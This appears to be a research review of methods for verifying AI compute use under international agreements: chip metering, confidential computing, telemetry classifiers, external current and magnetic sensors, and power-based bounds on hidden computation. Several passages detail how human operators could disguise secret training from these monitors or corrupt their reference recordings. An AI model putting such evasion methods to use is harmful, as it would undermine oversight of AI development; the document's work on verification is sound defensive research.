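O'Gara and colleagues based their study on an August 2024 workshop for specialists in hardware security, machine learning and policy. They describe three things a chip could help verify: how much computation it has done, what kind of work it is doing, and detailed properties of a model or its training data. To verify the amount of computation, the chip would need a secure meter that counts clock cycles or some other measure of activity. To identify the kind of work, a classifier could use readings from the chips or from the network switches between them.

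An operator might attack the measurements by tampering with a meter, or the classification by adding irrelevant computation to disguise a workload or spreading the work across several data centres. Signed readings help only against tampering. Disguised workloads produce genuine readings, so a verifier still needs a classifier that can handle them.

Here the suspected attacker is the chip's user, who has physical possession of it for years, whereas most chip security protects the user from outsiders. O'Gara and colleagues borrow a scale with three levels of adversary. At the lowest level, attackers spend little and strongly want to avoid discovery. At the middle level, they spend heavily but still want to stay hidden. At the highest, they spend heavily and don't care about being discovered.

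The middle level probably matters most to a verifier, since an operator that tampers openly has already given itself away. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) similarly argues that the goal should be tamper-evident hardware, which lets an inspector notice an attack afterwards, because tamper-proof hardware is too high a standard.

Ansari rated 20 proposed mechanisms by how close they are to use. He considers workload classification ready for cloud providers that cooperate, and expects versions that resist evasion to need more engineering but no fundamental research. On-chip metering still needs research and development. The cheapest approach would adapt the performance counters GPUs already have, but he judges it the weakest against a determined operator, because those counters are debugging tools that firmware can access.

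Some of the other parts are already available. NVIDIA's *Release Notes* for its confidential containers announce the general release of a design for running attested AI software on GPUs. NVIDIA also offers a free monitoring service, Fleet Intelligence, which combines telemetry with cryptographic checks of a GPU's integrity, according to a summary on daily.dev. But a program on the owner's computer collects the telemetry, so checking the GPU would not by itself stop the owner from changing the readings afterwards.

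| Part | State in 2026 | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Secure boot and attestation of GPUs | On sale | NVIDIA excludes sophisticated physical attacks |
| Attested software running with a GPU | On sale | Aimed mainly at protecting customers' data |
| Workload classifiers | Usable in cooperative clouds | Need genuine readings |
| Secure meters on the chip | Needs research and development | No working prototype |
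| Enclosures that detect tampering | Exist for smaller devices | Little testing on hot, fast AI chips |

Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop on-chip mechanisms, and that widespread deployment would take another four years. If they started at the end of 2026, the mechanisms would be widespread some time between 2032 and the end of 2034. Chips without them would remain in use in the meantime, which is why O'Gara and colleagues particularly value methods that work on existing hardware.

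False alarms are another obstacle. Some enclosures respond to tampering by erasing keys or disabling the chip, and O'Gara and colleagues point out that even a low rate of false alarms could disrupt training on thousands of chips. If each chip had one false alarm every ten years, a cluster of 10,000 would have almost three a day.

### Trusted execution environments and their record

A trusted execution environment, or enclave, is a protected area of the processor. It is the obvious place for a verifier's monitor, as it was for malware detectors that could not rely on the operating system. According to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026), an enclave encrypts a program's memory, detects changes to that memory, and attests to which software started inside it.

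However, researchers have repeatedly broken enclaves. Monfared and colleagues list successful attacks on Intel's and AMD's versions that exploited flaws in how the processor handles data or caused errors in its calculations. They also cite low-cost attacks that defeated NVIDIA's confidential computing, which extends the protected area from the main processor to the GPU.

Manufacturers fix many flaws once they know about them, so this record doesn't make enclaves useless. The bigger problem for verification is that enclave designers leave some attacks out of scope. NVIDIA aims to resist basic physical attacks, such as recording the traffic between a processor and a GPU, but not sophisticated ones. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), an analysis of NVIDIA's system, gives the example of opening a chip's package to probe the connections inside. *PAL*M* (2026), a research design for attesting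 to properties of AI workloads, also excludes physical attacks, including swapping one GPU for another.

Those limits are reasonable for a company protecting its data from a cloud provider's software or a dishonest technician, but much less so for a government that suspects another government, because the suspected government could put a laboratory next to the data centre.

### Confidential mode turns the counters off

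NVIDIA's system also conflicts with counter-based monitoring. Nertney and Mandakolathur explain that NVIDIA disables a GPU's performance counters in full confidential mode because they could reveal what the chip is doing. A separate developer mode keeps the encryption but makes the counters available. According to NVIDIA's August 2025 release notes, a GPU started in developer mode fails attestation. A verifier therefore cannot get both detailed counters and a valid attestation from these GPUs.

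In 2026, Asad and Grunseid found the same restrictions on newer chips. When they ran NVIDIA's profiling tool on B200 GPUs in confidential mode, the tool turned off its GPU tracing. NVIDIA also restricts precise timers in this mode because small differences in timing can reveal secrets.

Rahman and Tajdari's classifier needs only coarse readings, such as power draw and utilisation, but those may not be available either. In confidential mode, NVIDIA lets the server's management processor read only basic information about the card's health. This also affects the easier case of a cloud company monitoring its customers. If a customer rents a GPU in confidential mode, the company loses much of the information it could otherwise collect without the customer's help.

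A chip maker could resolve the conflict by letting an attested monitor read the counters while blocking everyone else. NVIDIA assigns each GPU to one virtual machine at a time, so the monitor would have to run either in the operator's virtual machine, where the operator might interfere with it, or in the GPU's firmware, which only NVIDIA can sign.

Confidential mode also slows some work. Asad and Grunseid, of the company Confidential.ai, measured a slowdown of about 1–3% for well-configured inference and 10–13% for training on eight GPUs. Poorly configured inference slowed by 30–40%. Training slows more than well-configured inference because its GPUs exchange a lot of data, which the system has to encrypt. If a rule required confidential mode for all training, developers would lose roughly a tenth of their computing power, and possibly more in clusters that span many servers, which the study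 did not cover.

### Trusting neither the computer nor the GPU

Monfared and colleagues tried to do without trusted hardware. The verifier sends the GPU a problem and measures how long the correct answer takes to arrive. A GPU that is busy with other work answers more slowly. The owner can delay an answer but cannot produce one faster than the available hardware allows. They tested four kinds of problem on two NVIDIA GPUs, the older T4 and the H100.

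| Problem | What it occupies | Time to detect other work | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searching for an input that gives a rare result | Memory and general-purpose cores | Long | Continuous power use |
| Multiplying large matrices | Tensor cores | Long | Continuous power use |
| Calculating a long chain of steps | General-purpose cores | Medium | Continuous power use |
| Answering questions about stored data | GPU memory | Short | Most of the GPU's memory |

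The search problem works like cryptocurrency mining. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the GPU needs 1/p attempts on average, but the time varies with luck and follows an exponential distribution, whose standard deviation equals its mean. The average of n answers therefore has a typical relative error of 1/√n, so the verifier needs about 100 answers to measure the GPU's speed to within 10%. A chain of steps involves no luck, and its timings were much more consistent.

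Running a language model on the same GPU slowed the answers, and larger models slowed them more. Each type of problem was sensitive to competition for the circuits it used. The matrix problem, for example, mainly revealed work on the tensor cores.

The memory test produced the clearest result. The verifier fills a large part of the GPU's memory with random data, which the owner can't compress. At unpredictable times, it sends a new random number and asks for a result that depends on both that number and the stored data. If the owner has moved the data to the host computer to make room for other work, the GPU has to fetch it over a slower connection. The extra delay is roughly:

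ΔT ≈ S / B

Here S is the amount of data the GPU has to fetch and B is the speed of the connection. With 60 GB of data on an H100, the delay was more than 350 milliseconds, and the two sets of response times were easy to tell apart. A language model with 72 billion weights didn't fit in the remaining memory, so it pushed some of the test data out, and the responses slowed noticeably.

The memory test used little extra power and hardly slowed models that fit in the remaining memory, but it left only about a quarter of the H100's typical 80 GB for useful work. This would be impractical on a GPU that legitimately runs a large model. The test is better suited to chips that the owner has declared idle, where it takes almost no memory away from useful work. The three other tests ran continuously, which noticeably reduced speed or greatly increased power use.

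These tests measure how busy a GPU is, not what it is doing. The competing work was language-model inference, so the experiments provide no evidence that the tests can distinguish inference from training. Monfared and colleagues set no thresholds and reported no false positive or false negative rates. A numerical fingerprint can confirm which model of GPU answered but not which individual chip, so a verifier would also need a reliable count of the owner's GPUs.

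Rahman and Tajdari learn much more from their readings than Monfared and colleagues do, but only if the hardware protects those readings from the owner. Monfared and colleagues need no such protection.

### Does coarse telemetry preserve privacy?

Rahman and Tajdari say their privacy-preserving method never accesses a model's design settings, but similar readings from MIT's cluster had already been enough to identify most types of network.

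In *Energon*, Chaudhuri, Shukla and colleagues (2025) used only a GPU's power draw and temperature, two of the nine readings in Rahman and Tajdari's study. Without administrator rights, they took about seven readings a second for two minutes while a model ran. A classifier identified the model's family with 95% accuracy for language models and 91% for vision models. It also recovered design details, such as the number of layers, with 100% accuracy.

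Those figures come from a small set of public models, and the classifier had seen other recordings of each one in training. A secret design that resembled none of them would be harder to identify. Chaudhuri and colleagues also took readings seven times as often as Rahman and Tajdari did. Even so, the number of layers is one of the design settings that a privacy-preserving method is supposed to keep secret.

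When the researchers told NVIDIA about the leak, the company replied that customers should turn telemetry off for more sensitive uses, including confidential computing. This is sensible advice for customers, but following it would remove the readings that a verifier needs.

Traffic between GPUs can reveal similar information. *NVBleed* (2025) used the timing of transfers on NVIDIA's GPU links to identify which scientific program or AI model was running. The best F1 scores were 88–89% with four GPUs and 73–82% with eight.

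Telemetry can also reveal information about a model's users. Fu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy Leakage from Recurrent State in LLM Inference*, studied language models that store a compressed summary of the conversation so far. The summary affects later calculations and so the GPU's power draw. They used power readings, taken from an ordinary account on the same machine, to infer the age of the person whose writing the model had processed. Their inferences were more accurate than a guess based on the ages in the training data.

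The observer in the experiment could send repeated requests within the person's session and calibrate the measurements, and the people were synthetic. A regulator that passively received one power reading a second would be in a much weaker position. I therefore consider leaks about model designs a realistic risk of coarse monitoring, and leaks about users a minor one.

The risk from leaked secrets depends on who receives the readings. A cloud company already has some of the information they reveal about its customers. An AI developer that sends readings to a regulator creates another way for its secrets to leak, and a leak from a military data centre would do even more harm. O'Gara and colleagues add that the fear of leaks could itself make developers race to stay ahead of their competitors.

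They recommend that chips disclose only narrowly specified information. For a training monitor, the classifier could run in an enclave and send a signed verdict once a day. A daily yes or no reveals far less about a model's design than 86,400 sets of readings, one per second. But the verifier would have no readings to re-examine if it doubted the verdict, and would depend entirely on the enclave and its software.

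## Can sensors outside the chip check what it is doing?

A verifier who can't trust a chip's own readings can measure its power draw or magnetic field from outside. By 2013, security researchers were using this approach to look for malware on devices that could not run their own monitor.

### Malware at the power socket

Many hospital devices run ordinary versions of Windows, but their manufacturers advise against installing antivirus software. In 2013, Clark, Ransford and colleagues tried to detect malware on such devices by measuring the current the devices drew from the wall socket (*WattsUpDoc*). They tested the method on a machine that mixes liquids for intravenous feeding and on an industrial computer of the kind that controls electrical substations.

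Their classifiers labelled five-second recordings as normal or abnormal. They were at least 94% accurate on malware from the training data. On unfamiliar malware, accuracy was 84.2% for the mixing machine and 91.3% for the substation computer. The researchers compare this with a commercial antivirus product's 55% detection rate, although accuracy and detection rate aren't directly comparable.

Both devices run a single application all day, so their normal power use is easy to learn. Clark and colleagues considered it impractical to work out what a general-purpose computer is doing from its power use alone. They also excluded attackers who design malware to evade power monitoring, reasoning that such attackers were rare. A verifier can't exclude them, because an operator who trains a model in secret will know about the sensor.

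### Listening from across the room

DARPA's *LADS* programme, which began recruiting researchers in 2015, aimed to separate the monitor completely from the device it protects. It covered radio emissions, sound, heat and power use, and concentrated on small embedded devices. *Computational Activity Monitoring by Externally Leveraging Involuntary Analog Signals (CAMELIA)* (Zajic, Prvulovic and colleagues, 2021) reports the results of one LADS project, which used antennas to pick up the radio signals that processors give off as they work.

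In one test, the researchers placed an antenna three to five metres from a small Linux board. They ran five standard programs, with and without added malware, and detected every infected run with no false positives. They ran each condition only 25 times, which is too few to rule out a false positive rate of a few per cent. The signal weakened by about 30% when they moved the board one metre to the side, and fell sharply beyond that.

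The same project produced a way to check that a device has really inspected itself. A verifier can ask a device to calculate a checksum, a number that depends on everything in its memory, and compare the answer with the correct one. Malware might calculate the right answer from a hidden clean copy of the memory. Earlier systems tried to catch this by timing the reply, as Monfared and colleagues did with a GPU's answers, but the small delay it causes is hard to notice in a long calculation.

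Sehatbakhsh, Nazari and colleagues (2019), in *EMMA*, held a magnetic probe about 10 cm above an Arduino Uno, a simple controller board, while it calculated the checksum. The calculation repeats a loop of 20 clock cycles, and the board runs at 16 million cycles a second, so the loop produces a signal at:

f = 16,000,000 / 20 = 800,000 cycles per second

If malware adds even one clock cycle to the loop, the frequency drops to about 762,000, which the probe can easily detect. Sehatbakhsh and colleagues tested four kinds of attack ten times each, detected all 40, and reported no false positives. However, the method requires a known-good recording of the same calculation, and it confirms only that the self-check ran properly, not what the device did afterwards.

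### A three-dollar sensor for hidden mining

*MagTracer* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2023) applied this kind of monitoring to GPUs. It detected cryptocurrency mining with a magnetic sensor that costs about $3 and attaches to the outside of a computer's case. Mining repeats the same mixture of calculation and memory access, which makes the current in the GPU's power cables rise and fall at a steady rate.

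The system detected more than 98% of mining on average across 14 GPU models, with a false positive rate below 0.7%. It also detected 97.4% in a room with more than 30 servers, so interference from nearby machines wasn't a serious problem. But when the researchers trained the classifier on one GPU model and tested it on the other 13, average detection fell to 83.3%, and on one model it was 49%. Detection also fell below 50% when a demanding game or graphics program ran alongside the miner.

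Xiao and colleagues also measured how much evading detection reduced a miner's output. Detection stayed above 81% until the miner was inactive for about 77% of the time, so evading detection much more often this way would mean giving up more than three quarters of the miner's income. Mixing two mining algorithms lowered detection to 70.6% and halved the speed of each.

### A current probe on an AI chip

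In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, published in September 2026, Gargiulo and Kulp tested whether a similar sensor could recognise AI training. They clamped a coil around the power cables of an NVIDIA H200, a data-centre GPU. The coil senses changes in the current, so the cables don't have to be cut. They recorded its signal about 10 million times a second, whereas Rahman and Tajdari's telemetry gave one reading a second.

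The main dataset has 930 recordings of five seconds each. For each of 17 language models with 4 to 21 billion weights, there are ten recordings of inference and 30 of training, in three forms. The other 250 recordings cover an idle GPU and 24 tasks unrelated to AI models, such as sorting and copying data.

A random forest first classified each recording as AI work or not, and then classified the AI work as training or inference. It correctly labelled 97% of recordings of models it had not been trained on. A program that always answered "training" would have scored 55%, the share of recordings that were of training.

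The weight update stands out because the GPU spends most of that step moving data to and from memory, so it draws less power than during the calculations before and after. Almost all the useful information was in fairly slow changes, below about 20,000 cycles a second. Reducing the recording rate 256-fold only lowered accuracy to about 95%, so a verifier could probably use much cheaper equipment.

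One weakness is that the inference recordings only cover models reading text. Chatbots also generate text, which loads a GPU differently, so the 97% figure leaves out one of the most common kinds of work in an AI data centre.

### Four ways to disguise training

Gargiulo and Kulp then played the role of an operator trying to make training look like inference. They tested four disguises on all 17 models, which added 680 recordings. The hardest to detect placed short bursts of LoRA (low-rank adaptation) training, which updates only a small set of weights, between periods of ordinary inference. The table gives 95% intervals for the detection rate, and the loss of training speed on the four models for which they report it.

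| Disguise | Detector trained without disguises | Detector trained on the other three disguises | Loss of training speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Splitting up the weight update | 100% | 100% | 28–56% |
| Slowing the GPU down | 74–92% | 100% | 39–42% |
| Mixing training with inference | 80–100% | 99–100% | 48–56% |
| Mixing LoRA with inference | 30–74% | 48–88% | 34–69% |
| The same, with an added detection rule | 90–100% | 98–100% | 34–69% |

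Rahman and Tajdari's telemetry study had no figures like those in the last column. A loss of 28 to 69% means the operator needs roughly 1.4 to 3.3 times as much GPU time to process the same text. That is a lot of extra GPU time, but an operator with plenty of spare GPUs might accept it.

The disguised LoRA training lost only 34% of its speed on the largest of the four models, so the most effective disguise didn't always slow training the most. LoRA also limits how much the model can change, which makes it more useful for adapting an existing model than for building a new one.

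The added rule detects the short drop in power during a weight update, even when the rest of the recording looks like inference. It works well, but the researchers designed it after finding out which disguise worked best. The 98–100% figure therefore shows that a verifier can respond to a known disguise, but not how well the rule would work against an operator who knew about it. The researchers set the rule to add no false alarms on their existing recordings, but it added some on recordings they had held back for testing.

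### Checking only the declared work

A classifier like this one has to learn what training looks like, including any disguises its designers can think of. In Tom Kimpson's *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, dated November 2026, the operator instead declares what the GPU will run, the verifier records the current during that work, and the monitor then flags anything different, much like Tang and colleagues' browser monitor.

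Kimpson also used a single H200 and a coil around its power cables, and made 23.4 hours of recordings. The declared work was a language model generating text, the same model reading prompts, and an idle GPU. Kimpson trained the monitor on these recordings using an isolation forest, a method that repeatedly splits the data at random. A window of readings unlike the others is separated from them after only a few splits, which gives it a high score.

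The monitor flags a five-second window if its score is above a threshold, which Kimpson set using separate recordings of declared work. It examines a new window every second and raises an alarm when three out of five successive windows are flagged, so one odd reading doesn't cause an alarm.

The monitor had been given no examples of training, but it flagged at least 99.9% of training windows. This included training disguised in five ways, such as alternating it with inference, running both at once and lowering the GPU's power limit. On a separate test day, Kimpson hid episodes of training lasting between five seconds and four minutes among ordinary text generation. The monitor detected all 188 episodes that Kimpson scored, with a median delay of 3.0 seconds.

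The result for the 188 episodes is slightly weaker than it looks. In 47 of them, an alarm was already active when the episode began, and Kimpson counted these as detected. All the episodes used the same disguise, which alternated training and inference. The most difficult disguise in the study, which ran training and inference at the same time with neither held back, did not appear on the test day. The monitor flagged every window of it in the earlier recordings, but the lowest score was barely above the threshold.

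### Loud and silent failure

The monitor relies entirely on reference recordings of declared work to define what is normal. Kimpson tested what happens when the reference is wrong and distinguished two kinds of failure.

In a loud failure, the monitor raises alarms during permitted work because the reference leaves out something the operator has declared. When the reference lacked idle time, for example, the monitor was in alarm for 99.97% of the time the GPU was idle. Such a monitor is useless, but the verifier can see that something is wrong and record the missing work.

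A monitor fails silently when it misses hidden training and raises no alarms during permitted work, so it appears to be working well. This can happen by accident. In one test, the recordings used to set the threshold included idle time, but the recordings the monitor learned from did not. The monitor scored the idle GPU as so unusual that the threshold was set far too high. It then missed all 188 episodes and raised no false alarms.

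An operator could also cause a silent failure on purpose, because the verifier makes the reference on the operator's own hardware. If the reference recordings include training, the monitor may treat training as normal. Kimpson compares this with a problem in nuclear disarmament, where inspectors who check a warhead against a template must first know that the template came from a real warhead.

A verifier can test for silent failure by running known training on the GPU and checking that the monitor flags it. The working monitor flagged all such training, while the one with the mismatched reference flagged only 0.17%. But this check isn't conclusive, because in another of Kimpson's tests a faulty monitor flagged ordinary training almost every time but missed a disguised version. The test therefore needs to include training that looks as much like the declared work as possible.

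Kimpson also recommends that inspectors witness the recording and make sure the operator cannot train during it. The recording should cover several days, because a short reference from a single day flagged 29% of text generation on other days, even with the same model and GPU. Finally, the verifier should set aside some recordings of declared work to check that the monitor accepts them.

One of the main attractions of an outside sensor is that it doesn't need the operator's cooperation. These precautions reduce that advantage, because the verifier has to control what runs on the operator's GPU for a while to make a trustworthy reference.

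### Which approach works better?

Kimpson also trained a classifier of Gargiulo and Kulp's design on the new recordings, so the two approaches can be compared on the same GPU. For each kind of disguise, Kimpson used a version of the classifier trained without examples of that disguise.

| | Classifier | Check against declared work |
|---|---|---|
| What it learns from | Permitted work, training and other disguises | Permitted work only |
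| Hidden episodes detected | 188 of 188 | 188 of 188 |
| False alarms in 0.475 hours of text generation | 3 | 0 |
| False alarms in 8.35 hours of idle time | 0 | 1 |
| Time in alarm during undeclared work unrelated to AI | 0% | 99.8% |
| What an alarm means | The GPU is probably training | The GPU is doing something undeclared |

The two methods detected hidden training about equally well, and there were too few false alarms to show whether either method raised fewer. The comparison gave the classifier an advantage, though, because it had been trained on data from the GPU it was monitoring. A real verifier would probably train a classifier on its own GPUs and then use it on someone else's.

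Kimpson tested this too, training two classifiers on Gargiulo and Kulp's published recordings and applying them to the new ones. Only one classifier's training data included examples of disguised training. Both correctly accepted text generation, which was missing from their training data. The classifier trained on disguised examples also caught all three runs in which training and inference ran together, but it labelled every window of ordinary prompt reading as training. The other mislabelled only 2.4% of prompt reading but completely missed the hardest of the three runs.

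Training on disguises improved detection but produced false alarms on a very common kind of work. Differences in equipment may explain some of this. Kimpson's version of the method reached only about 91% accuracy on Gargiulo and Kulp's recordings, where they reported 97%.

The check against declared work is harder to fool in principle, because hidden training has to look like one particular permitted job, not just unlike training. But like other monitors that learn only normal behaviour, it also raises alarms for unfamiliar work that no agreement forbids. For example, it flagged a training run that discarded all its weight updates and so produced no trained model. Kimpson therefore suggests treating an alarm the way nuclear inspectors treat an anomaly, as a reason to ask questions rather than as proof of a violation.

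The better choice depends on how predictable the work is. A data centre that runs the same few models for months could declare and record them all, but a cloud company whose customers start new jobs every minute would need a classifier. Kimpson did not test how the monitor performs as the list of declared work grows. A longer list might well make hidden training harder to detect, because it would widen the range of normal readings.

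### What would 10,000 GPUs produce?

If each of 10,000 GPUs produced one false alarm in 8.8 hours, as Kimpson's did, the verifier would receive:

10,000 / 8.8 ≈ 1,100 false alarms an hour, or about 27,000 a day

The true rate could be much higher, because the test was short. The GPU was idle for 8.35 of the 8.8 hours and generated text for only 0.475 hours. It read no prompts on the test day. If alarms occur at random at a constant rate and a monitor raises none in E hours, the 95% upper limit on that rate is about 3/E. For text generation, this is 3/0.475, or about 6.3 alarms an hour.

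| Assumed rate of false alarms | Per GPU per day | 10,000 GPUs per day |
|---|---|---|
| One in 8.8 hours, as measured | 2.7 | about 27,000 |
| Upper limit for idle GPUs (0.6 an hour) | 14 | about 140,000 |
| Upper limit for GPUs generating text (6.3 an hour) | 150 | about 1.5 million |

Even the lowest of these numbers is more alarms than any inspectorate could investigate one by one. For the data centre to average one false alarm a day, each GPU could average only one every 27 years.

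The verifier could instead look for alarms on many GPUs at once. If false alarms occurred independently at the measured rate and each lasted ten seconds, only about three of the 10,000 GPUs would show one at any moment, so a hidden training run on 500 GPUs would be obvious.

As with telemetry, though, the false alarms are unlikely to be independent. A routine software update might change the current drawn by thousands of GPUs in the same minute, which would look to the verifier much like a large hidden training run. An operator could give notice of updates, but each update might also require a new reference recording.

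### One GPU on a test bench

Both studies used a single H200, so neither shows whether a monitor trained on one GPU works on another of the same model, or whether one probe can monitor several GPUs at once. Rahman and Tajdari's telemetry classifier worked well on GPU models it had not seen, which is encouraging, but Xiao and colleagues' magnetic sensor did much worse on unfamiliar GPUs.

The models were also small. Gargiulo and Kulp's largest had 21 billion weights, and Kimpson used only one, with 168 million. Training across thousands of GPUs adds pauses and bursts of activity that don't occur on a single GPU, and these would change the readings both monitors rely on.

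No operator in either study adjusted a disguise after seeing how the monitor responded. Khasawneh and colleagues showed with malware detectors how much difference such adjustments can make. Kimpson's recordings also don't include disguised LoRA training, which Gargiulo and Kulp had the most trouble detecting. A monitor trained only on permitted work might catch it, but nobody has published a test of this.

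Kimpson's probe measured only the GPU's separate power cable, so it missed the current that the GPU draws through its slot in the server. Finally, the verifier needs access to the inside of every server to install the probes, and probably regular visits to check that nobody has moved or replaced them. Gargiulo and Kulp note that the probes would also need their own rules and protection against tampering. A company that wants to prove its good behaviour may accept these requirements, but a government with a military data centre is much less likely to.

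### Moving the sensor out of the server

A meter on the cable supplying a rack or building would be much less intrusive. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, argue that real agreements will rarely allow probes inside servers, and that meters further out would take perhaps ten readings a second. That is about a million times slower than Gargiulo and Kulp's probe.

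At this distance, the main sign of training is a regular rise and fall in power. The GPUs calculate together at high power, then exchange results at lower power, about once a second. The frequency of this cycle drifts as equipment heats up or slows down, so a test for one fixed frequency soon stops detecting it. Kimpson and colleagues used a method from sonar to track the changing frequency.

On simulated power readings, the method detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs from five minutes of data and raised false alarms in 1% of observations without a main training run. There are 288 five-minute periods in a day, so one meter for a building with 10,000 GPUs would raise about three false alarms a day. Individual probes on those GPUs would raise about 27,000 a day at the rate Kimpson measured.

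The strongest of eight disguises made the rhythm very irregular and hid training in up to 73% of five-minute observations. Over a full day, the method still detected at least 87% of runs disguised this way, with a false alarm rate of 0.1% per run. The disguise didn't slow the GPUs down, but in small experiments, training needed 93 to 267% more computation to reach the same result.

These figures come from a simulation, not a real data centre. One job accounted for 90% of the simulated building's peak computing power, so the results don't apply to a small training run hidden among a lot of inference. The meter also detects a regular rhythm rather than training itself, so other equipment or software that cycles about once a second could set it off.

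## How much hidden computation can a power meter rule out?

The sensors in the previous section identify the kind of work a GPU is doing. An agreement might also limit how much computation an operator may do, which the verifier would then have to measure. Energy use seems a natural measure, because every operation requires energy. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) suggested looking for data centres that use more energy than their reported work would explain. Ansari considers power monitoring ready for coarse detection, and writes that a verifier can convert power use into an approximate number of operations.

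In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) calculated how far an operator who wants to hide computation can distort that conversion. For an NVIDIA A100, an older data-centre GPU, they found that a power meter could fail to rule out hidden computation equal to 1.16 times the GPU's declared capacity.

### Why one reading fits many workloads

The power a GPU draws is roughly:

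P = rF + P₀

Here r is the energy each operation uses, F is the number of operations per second, and P₀ is the overhead, which the GPU draws regardless of how much it computes. *Energy Calculus* (2026) points out that a GPU at 10% utilisation uses more than 10% of its peak power because of this overhead.

A verifier could calculate F from the power reading if r and P₀ were fixed, but both vary, and r varies a lot. Kimpson and colleagues measured the energy of matrix multiplications on an A100 while changing one factor at a time.

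| What changes | Most expensive case compared with cheapest | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Number format, from 32-bit to 8-bit | 13.5 times | Measured |
| Data values | 1.88 times | Measured |
| Where the data is stored | 1.04 times | Measured |
| Clock speed and voltage | About 1.5 times | Estimated from physics |

Formats with fewer bits need less circuitry for each operation. A transistor uses energy when it switches, so multiplying zeros uses less energy than multiplying numbers whose bits keep changing. A faster clock usually needs a higher voltage, and the energy per operation grows with the square of the voltage. Where the data is stored made little difference here, but it would probably matter more for work that spends most of its time moving data.

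Bhalachandra, Austin and colleagues (2022) had already found that power draw depends on data values. In *Understanding the Impact of Input Entropy on FPU, CPU, and GPU Power*, they ran the same matrix multiplication on an A100 with different values, and the GPU's power draw varied by up to 67%.

The overhead also varies. An idle A100 drew between 62.9 and 96.2 watts, depending partly on what it had just been doing. Allowing for a 5% meter error, Kimpson and colleagues widened the range to 59.8 to 101.0 watts, a span of 41.2 watts.

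### Two limits on hidden work

On the A100, each operation in fp16, a 16-bit format common in AI, uses between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules (trillionths of a joule). The verifier has to accept any energy reading up to 2.19 picojoules per declared operation, because an honest operator's work might use that much. If the declared work used less, the difference could have powered hidden work.

The capacity of the GPU sets a second limit, because hidden work also takes time and the declared work has already used some of it. The most hidden computation that the verifier can't rule out is therefore the smaller of:

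energy limit: s × h + b

capacity limit: (1 − h) × γ

Both limits are in machines, where one machine is the most computation the GPU could do in the monitored period in the declared format. The symbols mean:

- h is the share of the GPU's capacity that the declared work uses.
- s is the uncertainty in the energy of a declared operation, divided by the energy of the cheapest hidden operation. The cheapest that the researchers measured was an 8-bit operation at 0.51 picojoules, so s = (2.19 − 1.10) / 0.51, or about 2.14.
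- b is the uncertainty in the overhead, divided by the power needed to run hidden operations at the GPU's top fp16 rate of 312 trillion a second. That power is about 159 watts, so b = 41.2 / 159, or about 0.26.
- γ (gamma) is the number of hidden operations that fit into the time of one declared operation. The A100's published peak speed is twice as high for 8-bit work as for fp16, so γ is 2.

The table applies these values to different levels of declared use.

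| Declared use (h) | Energy limit | Capacity limit | Hidden work not ruled out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.26 | 2.00 | 0.26 machines |
| 25% | 0.79 | 1.50 | 0.79 machines |
| 42% | 1.16 | 1.16 | 1.16 machines |
| 75% | 1.86 | 0.50 | 0.50 machines |

The energy limit rises with declared use because more declared work means more uncertainty about its energy. The capacity limit falls because less time is left. The two limits cross at 42% declared use, which is the worst case for the verifier.

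Working in watts gives the same result. At 42% use, the declared work runs at about 131 trillion operations a second and could draw anything from 144 to 287 watts. That range, plus the uncertainty in the overhead, leaves about 184 watts unexplained, enough for 361 trillion hidden 8-bit operations a second, or 1.16 times the GPU's top fp16 rate. The hidden work can exceed that rate because it uses the faster 8-bit format during the 58% of the time that the GPU is free.

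Above 42% declared use, the power meter adds nothing to what the verifier already knows from the GPU's capacity. It is more useful on an idle GPU, where it lowers the bound on hidden computation from 2 machines to 0.26. But the operator decides how much work to declare, so in general the verifier can guarantee only the worst-case bound.

### How realistic is 1.16?

The 1.16 figure is probably too high for secret training. Kimpson and colleagues expect anyone training a leading model to use 16-bit formats, because 8-bit training would not reach the same capability. If the hidden work is also in fp16, it runs no faster than the declared work and uses more energy per operation, and the bound falls to 0.66. Using published peak speeds also overstates how much computation an operator could hide. With the speeds the researchers achieved on their own GPU, the 8-bit bound would be 0.91.

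The formula also assumes that the declared work, the overhead and the hidden work all use the least possible energy at the same time, which may be impossible on a real GPU. In a test on another A100, the researchers fitted in 0.41 machines' worth of hidden work without exceeding the energy that the verifier would have to accept. The formula allows 0.72 at that test's level of declared use.

The true worst case for this setup therefore lies between 0.41 and 1.16 machines. Over a year, even 0.41 would equal about 150 days of the GPU running at full fp16 speed.

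### What would lower the bound?

The verifier can narrow the range by checking more things or by making assumptions about the operator. Kimpson and colleagues added these checks and assumptions one at a time, so each row in the table also includes those in the rows above it.

| Added check or assumption | Worst case, in machines | Can a verifier rely on it today? |
|---|---|---|
| The declared work ran in its declared number format | 1.16 | The study assumes so |
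| The verifier knows the clock speed and where data is stored | Not calculated | No |
| The verifier reruns the declared work on its own hardware | 0.34 | Only with a known clock speed |
| Hidden work uses at least as much energy per operation as two AI workloads the researchers measured | 0.071 | It is an assumption about the operator |
| The GPU is warm and has data loaded throughout | 0.059 | It is an assumption, but plausible for a busy GPU |

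The 1.16 figure therefore depends on one check. Without that check, the energy of a declared operation could vary by a factor of about 25 instead of two.

Rerunning the declared work would show how much energy it should have used, with some uncertainty because the verifier's GPU is not identical to the operator's. Measurements on three more A100s agreed to within 2–3%, but the researchers did not test other GPU models. They assumed a difference of 0.05 picojoules per operation, which cuts s to about 0.1 and gives a bound of 0.34. A difference of 0.2 picojoules would give a bound of about 0.54.

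But rerunning the work barely tightens the bound if the verifier doesn't know the clock speed. The operator could have run the same work at a different speed and voltage, which might change its energy by a factor of 1.5. The bound then stays at about 1. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* mentions that rerunning declared work tightens the bound sharply, but leaves out this condition.

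Kimpson and colleagues describe three ways to learn the clock speed, none of which is ready for use. The chip could send signed reports of it, the data centre could be required to hold it constant, or an antenna near the rack could detect it from the circuits' radio emissions. Signed reports would require trusting the chip again, which outside sensors were meant to avoid. The antenna wouldn't, but picking out one GPU's clock in a rack full of them is likely to be much harder than timing a loop on a single controller board, as Sehatbakhsh and colleagues did.

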